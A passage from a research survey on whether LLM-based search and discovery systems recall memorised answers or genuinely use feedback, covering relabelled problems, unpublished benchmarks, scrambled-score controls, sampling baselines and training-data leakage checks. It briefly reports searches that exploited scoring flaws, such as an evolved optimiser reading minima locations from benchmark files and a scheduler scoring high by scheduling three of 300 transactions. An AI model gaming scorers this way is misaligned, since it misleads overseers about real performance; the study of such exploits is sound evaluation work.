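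Both corrections are needed, but the second baseline is extreme because it assumes that the model chooses only from well-connected triples. If the model only favours them, the right baseline is somewhere between 9.5% and 27.3%, and the probability is between 0.02 and 0.29. The data are not enough to determine either value. The claim is weakened further because one of the three hits is 2-4-6, the line that the shuffled board shares with an ordinary one, so memory alone could have produced it. Without that triple, the model has two hits in six choices, which chance would match about half the time at the higher baseline.

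Evidence for recall needs the same care. In the run with almost no information, Haiku placed 56 of its 180 gates on 0-4-8, which is a diagonal on the ordinary board but a wrong line on the shuffled one. *Discovery or Recall?* takes this as a sign of memory, but the 56 gates may be copies of a single choice. The numbers 0, 4 and 8 are also the first, middle and last, so a model might pick them to spread its gates out. The anonymous prompt also lists 0-8 and 4-8 as connected pairs. If the last level used the same wiring, a preference for connected qubits would lead to the same triple.

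Haiku's 35 hits out of 89 at the anonymous level also need correcting for copies. That rate is above even the 27.3% baseline (p = 0.009), but the hits cover only three distinct lines. The write-up does not report the number of distinct triples for that run, so it is unclear whether any excess over the baseline would remain after the correction.

### A problem that relabelling cannot change

Renumbering the parts of some problems does not change the answer. In the second task in *Discovery or Recall?*, an eight-qubit circuit classifies networks of eight points as connected or not. Each example records which of the 28 possible links exist. Renaming the points never changes whether the network is connected, so the best design treats all eight qubits alike. Shuffling the qubits leaves that design unchanged, so a remembered answer would still be correct.

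The experiment therefore removed information instead. In one version, the starting program included the statement that each of the 28 features couples a pair of qubits. At generation 33, GPT-5.6-sol reasoned that 28 is the number of pairs among eight things, that the data are probably networks, and that the circuit should treat every qubit the same. Its score rose from 0.869 to 0.937 in that generation, and its final test accuracy was 96.0%. In the version without that statement, no model found a fully symmetric circuit in 80 generations, and GPT-5.6-sol reached a test accuracy of 90.0%.

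*Discovery or Recall?* attributes the whole difference to one sentence. That sentence was probably important, since the model's argument starts from it, but the second version also omitted the description of how the data enter the circuit and how the program reads the result. Each of the three models ran once per version. One succeeded with the sentence and none succeeded without it. If the sentence made no difference and exactly one of the six runs was going to succeed, there was a 50% chance that it would be a run with the sentence.

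The successful run was at first read as a discovery. A check of the prompt for words such as "symmetry" and "permutation" had missed a routine note about the data format.

### Altering the problem's size or its laws

A change can also leave the task recognisable but alter its best solution. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* with kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor. They shrank the data in 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark. One matrix multiplication, for example, became 16 times smaller in each dimension. The calculation stays the same, but the fastest way to divide up the work may change.

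One test compared an LLM agent with MetaSchedule, a conventional tuner that starts each task without knowledge of earlier ones. At the original sizes, the two performed roughly equally. At the small sizes, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65 to 71% of cases, depending on the LLM. MetaSchedule serves as the baseline without memory, but it may have done better at the small sizes because small kernels are easier to tune.

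In a separate experiment, Redko and colleagues found the repeated answer directly by asking two models for kernels at ten sizes and looking at the settings that control speed. For matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels, whatever size the prompt gave. Such fixed choices made kernels up to 1.76 times slower than kernels with the best settings.

This looks like the mistake a model would make if it were recalling a memorised answer, but the repeated values are probably conventions common in published code. A model that had never seen KernelBench would have learned them too. A model can fail an altered problem either because it memorised the original answer or because its general expertise no longer applies. To tell these apart, researchers need a change that stops the published solution from working but leaves the usual rules of thumb valid.

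Researchers who test models on scientific discovery also have to choose how much to change a known problem. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises earlier interactive benchmarks for keeping the standard laws and changing only their constants, since a model that knows the law then has only numbers to fit. It uses worlds with non-standard force laws, which the model has to find by placing particles and watching them move. *SciGame* (2026) pairs each real relation with an altered one under the same interface. The altered relations are dimensionally consistent, so a model can't spot the change by checking the units.

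*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives an example of partial recall in a task based on the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration. All 14 models recovered the published form of the law, but none recovered the full hidden law. Memory would explain the first result, but the second has at least two possible explanations. The models may have stopped at the familiar formula, or the rest of the hidden law may have been too hard to find. A version of the task with equally complex but unfamiliar structure throughout would help distinguish these explanations.

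### A score table that nobody has published

Researchers can also build a new problem instead of altering an old one. Giroux and colleagues designed a small convolutional network and a grid of 6 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 750 combinations of learning rate, network width, dropout rate and weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. They trained the network from scratch with every combination on a fixed small set of images and averaged the validation accuracy over several random starts. No earlier document contained these scores, so no model could have memorised them.

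HapBO had the lowest regret on this grid, averaged over ten runs. LGBO and BORA, which consult an LLM during the search, came next. LLAMBO, ColaBO (which builds the LLM's output into its statistical model) and the methods without an LLM did clearly worse.

This ranking resembles the one on the public neural-network tasks in HPOBench. There, HapBO had the lowest final regret at 0.0052, followed by LGBO at 0.0075 and BORA at 0.0081. All the others, including LLAMBO and ColaBO, were between 0.0090 and 0.0119. If memorised HPOBench scores had produced the public ranking, we would have no reason to expect a similar order on an unpublished table. One grid is a small sample, but the result favours expertise over recall as the explanation for the ranking.

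The study reports no blind guess for the new grid, so it can't compare guesses on public and unpublished tasks. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that made such a comparison in school mathematics, using GSM8K, a popular set of word problems, and an unpublished set built to mirror it. Accuracy was up to 13% lower on the unpublished set.

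An unpublished table can still resemble published ones. Most small image networks work best with similar learning rates and moderate dropout, so a model that remembers a good setting from an old benchmark may do well on a new one. Giroux and colleagues think the new grid should measure the ability to make a sensible guess from general knowledge. They also disclose using generative AI tools to produce the data for this experiment. If a tool helped to choose the ranges, those ranges may follow conventions that another LLM would expect. A grid with an unusual best setting would be a harder test, provided the scores could guide a search towards it.

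### Generating problems in quantity

A single new problem takes effort to build and supports only weak conclusions, so some researchers generate many. Redko and colleagues produced 100 two-variable functions by randomly combining powers, sines and cosines. Another 100 tasks involved finding the hidden constants of systems such as springs and pendulums, with a random disturbance added. They compared three LLMs with CMA-ES, a conventional method that samples points from a distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution based on their scores. Each method had 50 trials. They also used BBOB, a public benchmark, and named it in the prompt.

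| Problems | Tasks | Average wins for the LLM | Average wins for CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random functions | 100 | 82 | 18 |
| New physical systems | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| BBOB, two variables | 48 | 26 | 22 |
| BBOB, five variables | 48 | 13 | 35 |

The LLMs did best on functions they could not have memorised, so a win over a conventional method does not imply recall. But the table can't rule out contamination of BBOB, because the new functions have a different shape. The task was to minimise the absolute value of a random expression. Wherever the expression changes sign, its absolute value falls to zero, usually along a whole curve, so there are many perfect answers. Redko and colleagues note that the models move greedily from the best point so far, which works well when good points are plentiful. The LLMs lost on the physical systems, where the best points are isolated.

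A comparison of old and new problems is fair only if they have the same character. *Automatic Design of Optimization Test Problems with Large Language Models* (2026) uses an LLM to write new functions to match numerical descriptions of a target's landscape, and a set of optimisation algorithms ranks in a similar order on these as on the originals. The drawback for a contamination test is that the LLM was trained on the optimisation literature, so its functions may borrow from published ones. Random shifts could at least move their optima.

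Novel tasks are harder to create for algorithms and whole programs. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates algorithm-discovery tasks in machine learning automatically, whereas the earlier collections it lists have 7 to 75 tasks each. It also warns that agents may reproduce public solutions found online or remembered from pretraining. A generated task is therefore only as new as the components needed to solve it. *FrontierOR* (2026) takes its 180 optimisation tasks from published papers and scores the programs on hidden instances. Hiding the instances stops a model from reciting their answers, but the model can still recall the method from the paper.

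Generated problems can also leak their answers through their data files. *ARES-LSHADE* (2026) used an LLM to improve an optimiser for GNBG, a benchmark of artificial functions. An early version won on all 24 problems because it read the positions of the minima from the benchmark's data files and started its final search there. The researchers became suspicious of the perfect score and removed that component. The leak did not involve memorisation, so a test based on publication dates would have missed it. The researchers now declare which data fields their algorithm reads and recommend that others do the same.

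### Structure must matter, and labels must be arbitrary

A task can test whether a model finds a hidden structure only if the score depends on that structure. In the third task in *Discovery or Recall?*, models had to design circuits that classify the states of a ring of eight quantum spins, and the hidden structure was a particular symmetric coupling. All three models reached 100% test accuracy within nine generations without it. The researchers then cut the training data to 24 examples and rewarded small circuits. In response, 49 of Sonnet's 70 proposals contained no gates, and its best empty circuit classified every test example correctly because the fixed parts of the program were enough to solve the task.

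A check beforehand would have shown this. Researchers can score designs with and without the hidden structure before any LLM takes part, as Baumann and colleagues did for tic-tac-toe. They should also score designs with the structure in the wrong place. If these score as well as designs with it in the right place, the task doesn't reward a model for finding the right place.

Relabelling is also less useful when the labels carry meaning, which matters most for neural architecture search. Qubit numbers are arbitrary, so shuffling them takes away no expertise, but an operation's name describes what it does. Suppose researchers secretly swapped two operations in NAS-Bench-201, so that "3×3 convolution" ran average pooling. A memorised cell would become wrong, but so would a cell chosen using sound knowledge of convolutions, and the test could not tell recall from expertise. Hyperparameters pose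 the same problem, because a learning rate of 0.01 is not an arbitrary label.

For these tasks, it is better to retrain the designs on a different dataset, chosen so that the old winner is no longer the best. The names keep their meaning and expertise still helps, but the memorised design loses its advantage. Running random search on both datasets would correct for a difference in difficulty, as in the timing test.

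### How long a new problem stays new

A private benchmark starts to become less reliable as a test once it is published. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, forums and other datasets. Even a benchmark with restricted access may reach a model indirectly, for example when developers train the model on another model's output. Keeping everything private avoids some of this exposure but makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. Giroux and colleagues put their project's code on GitHub, which helps others repeat their work but also means future models may be trained on it.

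Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing benchmark questions as the internal values that a model computes when it reads them. A model could then answer the questions, but developers would not have their text to train on. They would publish the expected answers as ordinary text, arguing that an answer is useless without its question. That reasoning would not hold for a tabular benchmark, which lists each score with the design that earned it, so the answers can be understood without separate questions.

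Some problems take much more work to replace than others. The shuffled tic-tac-toe board is no longer secret, because *Discovery or Recall?* prints both the wiring and the number used to generate the shuffle. Generating a new shuffle takes a fraction of a second. Replacing the table of 750 networks means training all of them again on different data.

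## Checking whether the search itself does the work

Relabelled boards and unpublished score tables change the problem, but researchers can also keep it the same and check whether the model used the scores it received. If a run does just as well without the scores, the good result must come from recall, general expertise or the prompt.

One control is to ask the same model for many independent designs without showing it any scores, then keep the best, using the same total compute as the search. Another is to run the search as usual but attach the scores to the wrong designs. Researchers can also track the quality of the proposals from the first one onward, which needs no extra runs.

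A search that fails these controls has made little use of feedback, but this isn't evidence that the model memorised the answer. An engineer who relied on sound rules of thumb and ignored the scores would also fail them, even on an unpublished problem. Passing them doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a model can start from a remembered design and use the scores to improve it.

### The best of many independent guesses

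Independent sampling can find answers that a single blind guess would miss. If a model writes an excellent design once in 500 attempts on average, the chance that the design appears at least once in 2,000 attempts is 1 − (499/500)<sup>2000</sup>, or about 98%, and the scorer will then pick it out. The control therefore measures what the model can produce without feedback, including answers it rarely recalls.

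*Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to nine mathematical problems from the paper on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which LLMs repeatedly revise earlier programs. One problem is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best of the randomly sampled programs matched AlphaEvolve on two problems, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, the system from the tic-tac-toe experiment, on eight. Gideoni and colleagues suggested that some of the reported improvements came from how people had formulated the problems, which made them easy to optimise, rather than from the search.

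The full version, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), has less striking numbers. Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods $20 each per problem, using Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The simple methods were independent sampling and sequential sampling, which showed the model three programs chosen at random from those in the previous batch that had run, with their scores. The AlphaEvolve results are the published ones, which probably took a much larger budget.

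| Method | Matches or beats ShinkaEvolve | Matches or beats AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Sequential sampling | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| ShinkaEvolve | | 3 of 9 |

The drop from eight to four may be partly due to tuning. For the full version, the researchers adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because it could not compete with the simple methods at its defaults. The simple methods also test different things. Sequential sampling receives scores, so its success suggests that ShinkaEvolve's elaborate search procedure adds little, but not that feedback adds little. Only independent sampling tests whether feedback helps, and it did worse than ShinkaEvolve on five of the nine problems.

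The same results are also evidence about memorisation. Gideoni and colleagues rule out memorised answers because Gemini's knowledge cutoff, January 2025, came several months before the AlphaEvolve paper. That argument doesn't account for post-training, or for the records that stood before AlphaEvolve. But independent sampling fell short of those older records on seven of the nine problems. The gap was widest on the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, where the goal is to maximise the number of equal spheres touching a central one. Independent sampling reached 438, against an old record of 592. The figure 592 may well have been in the model's training data, but the model evidently could not write out the arrangement.

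On each of the other two problems, the simple methods and ShinkaEvolve all reached the same value, slightly better than the old record. In one of these, the uncertainty inequality, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain constant as small as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered the constant from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions and make the calculation more stable. With this new formulation, both simple methods and ShinkaEvolve found 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. This supports their explanation that the formulation, which people had chosen, limits what any search can find.

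They also cite *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, in which Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It reports that a good formulation, or a mention of a relevant theorem, can determine whether the system improves a bound or gets stuck.

Hints in the prompt can have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem gives the best known result and advises on where to put large and small circles. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a plain prompt. Six runs are too few to rule out chance. If the prompt made no difference, four successes in six runs would include all three runs with hints 20% of the time. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct its typical errors.

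### What counts as equal cost

A fair comparison of evolutionary search with independent sampling depends on how one measures the computing resources each uses. Each prompt in an evolutionary search contains the program to revise and several earlier ones, so it uses more tokens than a request for an independent sample. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 logged searches with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. A proposal in a search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gives the search about six times as many tokens.

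With the same number of tokens, evolutionary search beat independent sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and fell just behind on one. It led by 23 to 28% on the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Gideoni and colleagues also found that independent sampling scored lower on this problem (0.0334) than ShinkaEvolve (0.0356) and sequential sampling (0.0365). Revising earlier programs clearly works better on this problem than starting afresh each time.

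A lead of less than 5% can matter. In the circle problem, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.63586, a gain of about 0.07%. The evolutionary methods in the token study led by 1 to 4% on circle packing, so feedback may account for the whole difference between an ordinary packing and a record one. The comparison also favours sampling because it stopped while the evolutionary searches were still improving, whereas doubling the number of samples at the end added nothing on circle packing and 0.4% on two other tasks. Oved and colleagues therefore treat the leads they report as lower bounds.

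Some of the apparent benefit of search came from faulty scoring. On a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, the best evolved program scored 5.06 times as high as the best sample, but it scheduled only three transactions. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02. A search that finds such a flaw can copy the exploit into most of its later programs, so it can use feedback without producing a good design.

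In most architecture searches, training the candidates costs more than running the LLM. In the 17 main runs of AgentNAS, for example, Jeong and colleagues spent $220 on the LLM and $768 on computing. An equal-cost comparison for systems like this should therefore give the independent designs the same training time as the designs in the search, rather than the same number of tokens.

Comparing a long search with a single attempt is unfair because the search gets more attempts, which may account for some of the 400-point gain from repeated revision in *ALE-Bench*. Gideoni and colleagues ran ten of the contest problems with 50 programs per method, and independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten.

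A search can get feedback from error messages as well as from scores. When Gideoni and colleagues moved on to machine-learning competitions, the first version of a program almost never ran, so they had to let both simple methods, independent and sequential sampling, use error messages to correct their programs. Even then, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on only two of the ten competitions, while sequential sampling did so on six.

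### Scrambling the scores

Scrambled feedback is a more direct test because the model still receives a full history of designs and realistic scores. If shuffling the scores does not change the results, the model was not using the information about which score belonged to which design.

Two studies of this kind seem to contradict each other. *LM-Searcher* reached a lower test accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 with scrambled scores.

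| Scores shown to the model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 94.20 | 72.96 | 46.51 |
| Scrambled | 93.87 | 71.89 | 46.25 |

The drops are only 0.33, 1.07 and 0.26 points, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. But this benchmark leaves little room for larger drops. On CIFAR-100, random search scored 72.07% in the paper, so with scrambled scores the model did no better than picking cells at random. Its whole advantage over random search on that dataset seems to have come from feedback.

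A biology study found the opposite. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested an LLM agent that chooses which genes to switch off in human cells. The agent picks 128 genes from more than 18,000 in each of five rounds. A gene counts as a hit if switching it off has a large effect on a chosen measurement, such as the production of an immune signal called interleukin-2. The researchers looked up the effects in five published datasets. The table gives the number of hits per search, averaged across the datasets.

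| Model | True feedback | Scrambled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

All three models did slightly better with scrambled scores than with real ones, presumably by chance. Picking genes at random gave 30.3 hits on average. Qwen did no better than that with either set of scores, so it apparently had no useful prior knowledge. Claude found three-quarters more hits than random selection and kept that advantage when the scores were scrambled, so the advantage must have come from prior knowledge.

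It is unclear what kind of knowledge this was. Claude may have used general knowledge of which genes control the immune system, hits memorised from the papers that published these datasets in 2021 and 2022 in journals including *Science* and *Nature*, or both. Scrambling the feedback can't separate the two because it leaves both intact.

In at least some of the datasets, it was possible to learn from the scores. Gupta and colleagues gave two conventional methods the numerical representations that Llama computes for the genes. On the interleukin-2 data, a Gaussian process, a statistical model often used in Bayesian optimisation, found 148 hits, while the Llama agent found 39. The Gaussian process did worse than random selection on the other four datasets, but the simpler linear method beat the agent on three of those.

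### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is that *LM-Searcher* trained Llama 3.1 8B on 228,000 examples of this task, while the gene study used the model without any such training. Each example lists designs with their accuracies and candidates without accuracies, and the right answer is the best candidate.

The prompts also differ in how much meaning they carry. *LM-Searcher* replaces every design with a code such as 333123, in which each digit stands for an operation, and the example prompt in the paper doesn't explain the digits. A model that receives only codes has little information to use except the scores. But a model that receives a gene's name may also use what it learned about that gene in training, and can produce a respectable list without using the scores.

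It also matters whether the model chooses its answer from a list or writes it out. *LM-Searcher* chooses one of ten randomly generated designs, whereas the gene agent has to write out 128 names. *LM-Searcher* reports that the same base model, when trained to write new designs instead, reached only 69.51% on CIFAR-100, well below random search.

The studies don't really conflict. A model can use feedback when it has been trained to, the meaning of the designs is hidden and it chooses from a short list. In the gene study, general-purpose models had to write long lists of familiar names, and they didn't use feedback. Running the untrained Llama on the coded designs would show how much of the difference comes from training. The newest model in the gene study's test was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and current models may use feedback better.

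The scrambled-feedback results are for the version of *LM-Searcher* that used codes, but a later version would be a more interesting subject for the test. The developers trained it further on 1,000 examples that spelled out the operations used in NAS-Bench-201. It then reached 73.51% on CIFAR-100, the maximum Dong and Yang list for the benchmark. If those examples came from the benchmark, this version may have learned some of the answers.

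A common problem with these experiments is that scrambled scores both remove information and mislead a model that relies on them, so a drop in performance can exaggerate how much the true scores helped. A third run, in which the model is given its earlier designs without any scores, would separate the benefit of true feedback from the harm of false feedback.

The scrambling must also cover every route by which scores reach the search. *FGSS-BO* (2026) scrambled only the results used to build its system's summary of what had worked so far, while other parts of the search still received the true results directly. Over six pairs of runs, true feedback improved the final score by 0.0275 on average, but the 95% interval, −0.0232 to 0.0850, includes zero. Scrambled feedback gave faster early progress, but that difference could also be chance. With so few runs and only some of the feedback scrambled,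 the experiment doesn't show that the system ignores feedback.

### From the first proposal onward

If a model remembers an excellent design and uses it, its first proposal should already be excellent, whereas if the search finds the good design, the early proposals should be mediocre and the later ones better. Jeong and colleagues trained the first working architecture from AgentNAS in full on six tasks, so it can be compared with the design the LLM chose after up to 160 trials. They also kept the first architecture and let the LLM tune only its training settings. The figures are errors, in per cent except for Darcy Flow.

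| Task | First design | First design, settings tuned | Chosen after the LLM's search | Best published result in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFARTile | 69.64 | 57.23 | 11.20 | 7.72 |
| Spherical | 77.32 | 68.41 | 45.08 | 48.23 |
| Chesseract | 44.57 | 40.93 | 33.84 | 31.17 |
| NinaPro | 13.81 | 10.32 | 8.35 | 6.37 |
| Darcy Flow | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Language | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 2.08 |

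CIFARTile has four classes, so guessing would give an error of about 75% if the classes are equally common. The first design was barely better than that, even though the LLM had been able to inspect the data beforehand, so the LLM did not begin with a remembered solution. Tuning the training settings alone cut the error by 12 points, compared with 58 points for changing the architecture as well.

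The Spherical task, which uses photographs projected onto a sphere, provides similar evidence in a case where the model could more easily have recalled an answer. AgentNAS hid the names of the Unseen NAS tasks, including CIFARTile, but not those of the NAS-Bench-360 tasks, including Spherical. The model therefore had the name of a benchmark that had been public for years, but its first design still had an error 29 points higher than that of the best published design.

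However, the best design can improve on the first even if the model learned nothing from feedback. If a model produced 160 independent designs of varying quality, the first would be the best only once in 160 times, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. Jeong and colleagues themselves describe LLM proposals as close to independent samples. To show learning, a study would have to find that late proposals beat early ones on average, or that the search beats 160 designs the LLM made without seeing any scores. AgentNAS has no such control. The fall from 69.64% to 11.20% is large enough to make feedback a plausible cause, but a lucky draw from a varied set of architectures could also produce it.

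Language shows the opposite pattern. The first design had an error of 0.32%, lower than the later choice and every published result in the comparison. The model can't have copied one of those published designs, because none was as good, even though such a strong first design looks like recall. The blinded model was also told only that the data were sequences of tokens, and choosing a network suited to sequences is ordinary expertise.

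The difference between 0.32 and 0.85% is also too small to interpret, because the LLM's chosen design had an average error of 1.64% over ten runs of AgentNAS on this task, with a standard deviation of 1.31 points. The LLM's search was guided by the error on validation data after a shortened training run. That error fell from 9.98 to 5.98%, but the improvement did not carry over to the test data.

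The Language data also look odd, because the LLM's fully trained designs had a median validation error of 7.47% across the ten runs but a median test error of 1.16%. The final networks were trained on the validation data too, which would lower the test error a little, but hardly by that much. The test set may be easier, or many of its words may also appear in the training data. In either case, a very low test error on the first attempt would be less remarkable than it looks.

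A conventional search can show whether the LLM stopped improving because no better design was left to find. In ten runs per task, AgentNAS's evolutionary stage significantly improved on the LLM's chosen design on Spherical, CIFARTile and Chesseract, so a search without any training data could find better designs from the point where the LLM stopped. GPT-4's proposals in GENIUS got worse as the search went on, which suggests a similar weakness in using scores.

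Noisy scoring can also make scores appear to rise when the designs haven't improved. Gideoni and colleagues had several systems search for the best way to combine LLM calls when answering questions from a mathematics competition, with only 90 scored answers for each design. The winning designs lost more than 10% in accuracy on the next year's questions, compared with about 5% for taking the most common of several answers. Their scores were also lower than the search had reported when they were re-tested on the original questions, because the searches had partly selected designs whose scores were high by chance. Researchers should therefore score the first and best designs again before comparing them.

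### Overlap with known designs

Researchers can also count how many of a model's proposals already exist. Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues (2025) did this for materials in *LLEMA*, checking proposals against the Materials Project, a public database of known and computed compounds. Their system, also called LLEMA, uses an LLM to propose compounds that meet several property limits, such as a minimum hardness. The LLM is given earlier successes and failures and a set of chemical rules, such as replacing an element with another from the same group of the periodic table. The table gives average percentages over four tasks.

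| Method | Proposals already in the Materials Project | Proposals that meet all the limits |
|---|---|---|
| LLM asked directly | 95.3 | 4.4 |
| With earlier candidates and their results | 58.3 | 15.1 |
| With evolutionary search but no chemical rules | 25.3 | 29.8 |
| LLEMA | 16.6 | 30.2 |

For one class of insulators, almost all the proposals from direct prompting were in the database. Abhyankar and colleagues call this overlap a memorisation rate, and the model surely learned many of these compounds from its training data. But it had not memorised the answers to the tasks. Even if every successful proposal was a known compound, fewer than one in 20 of the known compounds it proposed met the property limits.

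The fall from 95.3 to 16.6% doesn't show that the model relied less on memory, because the rules tell it to alter compounds. A compound with one element replaced may no longer match any entry in the database, even if the model remembered the original. Abhyankar and colleagues point out that one of LLEMA's proposals, Hf<sub>0.5</sub>Zr<sub>0.5</sub>O<sub>2</sub>, belongs to a family of hafnium–zirconium oxides that researchers had already studied for the same purpose. A database of compounds covers only part of what an LLM has read, so a thorough check would also have to include the research literature.

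The rise in successful proposals also needs some caution, because LLEMA scores known and new compounds differently. It looks up a compound's properties in databases and uses machine-learning predictions only if it finds no match, so a search that moves away from known compounds relies increasingly on predictions. Some of the new successes may be compounds whose properties the prediction model overestimates, and a search driven by scores would tend to favour those.

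### New designs from old parts, and old designs found again

Overlap is even harder to interpret for neural architectures. In NAS-Bench-201, every possible cell is in the published table, so the overlap is always 100% whatever the model has memorised. In open-ended code, overlap can be understated because two programs can look different and define the same network. A filter that compares text would therefore accept a renamed copy as new. Comparing the networks' structure or outputs would catch more copies, but a copy with a trivial change, such as one extra layer, could still get through.

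A network can also be new as a whole even when all its parts are familiar. Jeong and colleagues sorted 41 of the starting designs that their LLMs produced into ten standard families, such as residual networks, transformers and recurrent networks. Many of the complete designs beat the published results, so the LLMs had not simply copied the published designs. But they had learned the components, and probably many of the usual ways to combine them, from the research literature.

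Reaching a known design does not prove recall either, because if a problem has one best solution, every good search should find it. Independent sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve all reached the same value, 12.88923, when placing 16 points to minimise the ratio of the largest distance between points to the smallest. Conventional methods also seem to agree on one NAS-Bench-201 cell, and they have no training text to recall it from.

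Recording when the known design appears is more informative than recording only whether it appears. A random search that tries 100 different cells from NAS-Bench-201 has a 0.64% chance of including the best of the 15,625, and a 0.0064% chance of trying it first. If an LLM proposes that exact cell on its first attempt, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but expertise could explain it by reducing the number of plausible cells. If the cell appears after 80 trials, the earlier scores may have guided the model to it. Repeating the run with scrambled scores would show whether the model still finds it.

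## Testing the tests on models whose training data are known

A blind guess, a comparison by publication date or a run with scrambled scores can only suggest that a model has memorised an answer. To find out how often such a test is right, researchers need models whose training data they know, but developers rarely publish those data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2024, none of the ten leading models on one public leaderboard had disclosed its training data.

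Some developers of open models release the training text, which anyone can search for a benchmark. Researchers can also train a model themselves and plant test problems in its data. Either way, they can run a contamination test on problems the model has seen and on problems it hasn't, then count the correct detections and false alarms. A planted HPOBench answer, for example, would be a harder positive control than the famous test functions in the HapBO study.

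### Searching the training data

The largest search of this kind for software is by Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*. They looked for 83 programming benchmarks in the training data of StarCoder, an open model for code from 2023. The data come from public GitHub repositories, and the search covered 46 million files in Python, Java, C and C++. That meant comparing about 1.7 trillion pairs of texts, so the researchers used a fast filter before anyone read anything:

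1. Split each text into overlapping pairs of neighbouring tokens.
2. Reduce each set of pairs to a short list of numbers, using a method called MinHash that tends to give similar texts the same numbers.
3. Sort the lists into groups, so that only texts with matching numbers are compared.
4. Calculate the Jaccard similarity of each remaining match, which is the number of token pairs the two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Keep the match if this is above 0.7.
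5. Have two people judge whether the texts are really duplicates, and a third settle any disagreement.

In the last step, people rejected about seven in ten of the matches. The table shows the confirmed results for five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Problems | Share found in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Repairing short programs | 40 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | Recognising duplicated code | 912 | 55.7% |
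| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults | 500 | 10.6% |
| HumanEval | Writing short functions | 164 | 1.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, code generation | Solving competition problems | 511 | 0% |

The average leakage rate was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. QuixBugs, which has only 40 programs, contributes more than half of the Python average. The rate given for APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, also appears to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues list 108 leaked problems and a rate of 10.8%, but 108 out of 10,000 is 1.1%. Correcting this lowers the Python average to about 4.5%. Across all the benchmarks, about 1.4% of the problems were in the training data.

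QuixBugs leaked into the training data because somebody's copy of the whole benchmark was on GitHub. Many other problems got in through personal repositories of LeetCode solutions.

StarCoder did better on the problems it had seen. The seven-billion-parameter version solved 4.4% of the leaked APPS problems on the first attempt, compared with 0.9% of the others. With three attempts per problem, the figures were 13.3% and 2.2%. The percentages for the leaked problems are consistent with a group of 45, of which the model solved six with three attempts. If its true success rate on them had been 2.2%, the chance of six or more successes would be below 1 in 1,000.

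Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a difference in difficulty is plausible, because the leaked problems are ones that people had solved and posted online and are probably easier than average. The model also failed all three attempts on nearly 87% of them, so having a problem in the training data was usually not enough for the model to solve it.

### Searching for architectures and settings

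The same corpus would be a good place to look for NAS and hyperparameter benchmarks, because StarCoder's data run from 2015 to 2022, a period that includes the release of both NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench. But the method would need changes, because it compares whole texts and a winning cell is a single line. If a cell with 20 distinct token pairs appears in a paper with 5,000, the Jaccard similarity is 20/5,000, or 0.4%, and the filter would discard the match.

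To search for designs, researchers should instead check whether a file contains a given string. For NAS-Bench-201, they could take the 100 best cells and search for each one in every notation in use, along with any other cells that define the same network. They should also search for 100 mediocre cells. If the best cells appear much more often, a model has had more opportunity to learn them. For HPOBench, the unusual list of tree depths would be easy to find. A tuned setting such as a learning rate of 0.01 is common, so it would count as a match only if it appeared near the dataset's name.

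Even a careful search of the training data would miss some text that reveals the answer. A statement that the strongest cells use 3×3 convolutions on most of their connections reveals much of the answer without containing any cell. The search would also miss a renamed or reordered version of the winning program. Scores are hard to match too, because a table may give an accuracy of 94.37% as an error of 5.63%, or round it to 94.4%.

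A text search can't read score tables stored in binary files, but a model trained on text probably wasn't trained on them either. If somebody has converted the tables to text, for example in a log or a spreadsheet, the model may have seen the scores, and the search will miss them if it looks for the numbers in the wrong format.

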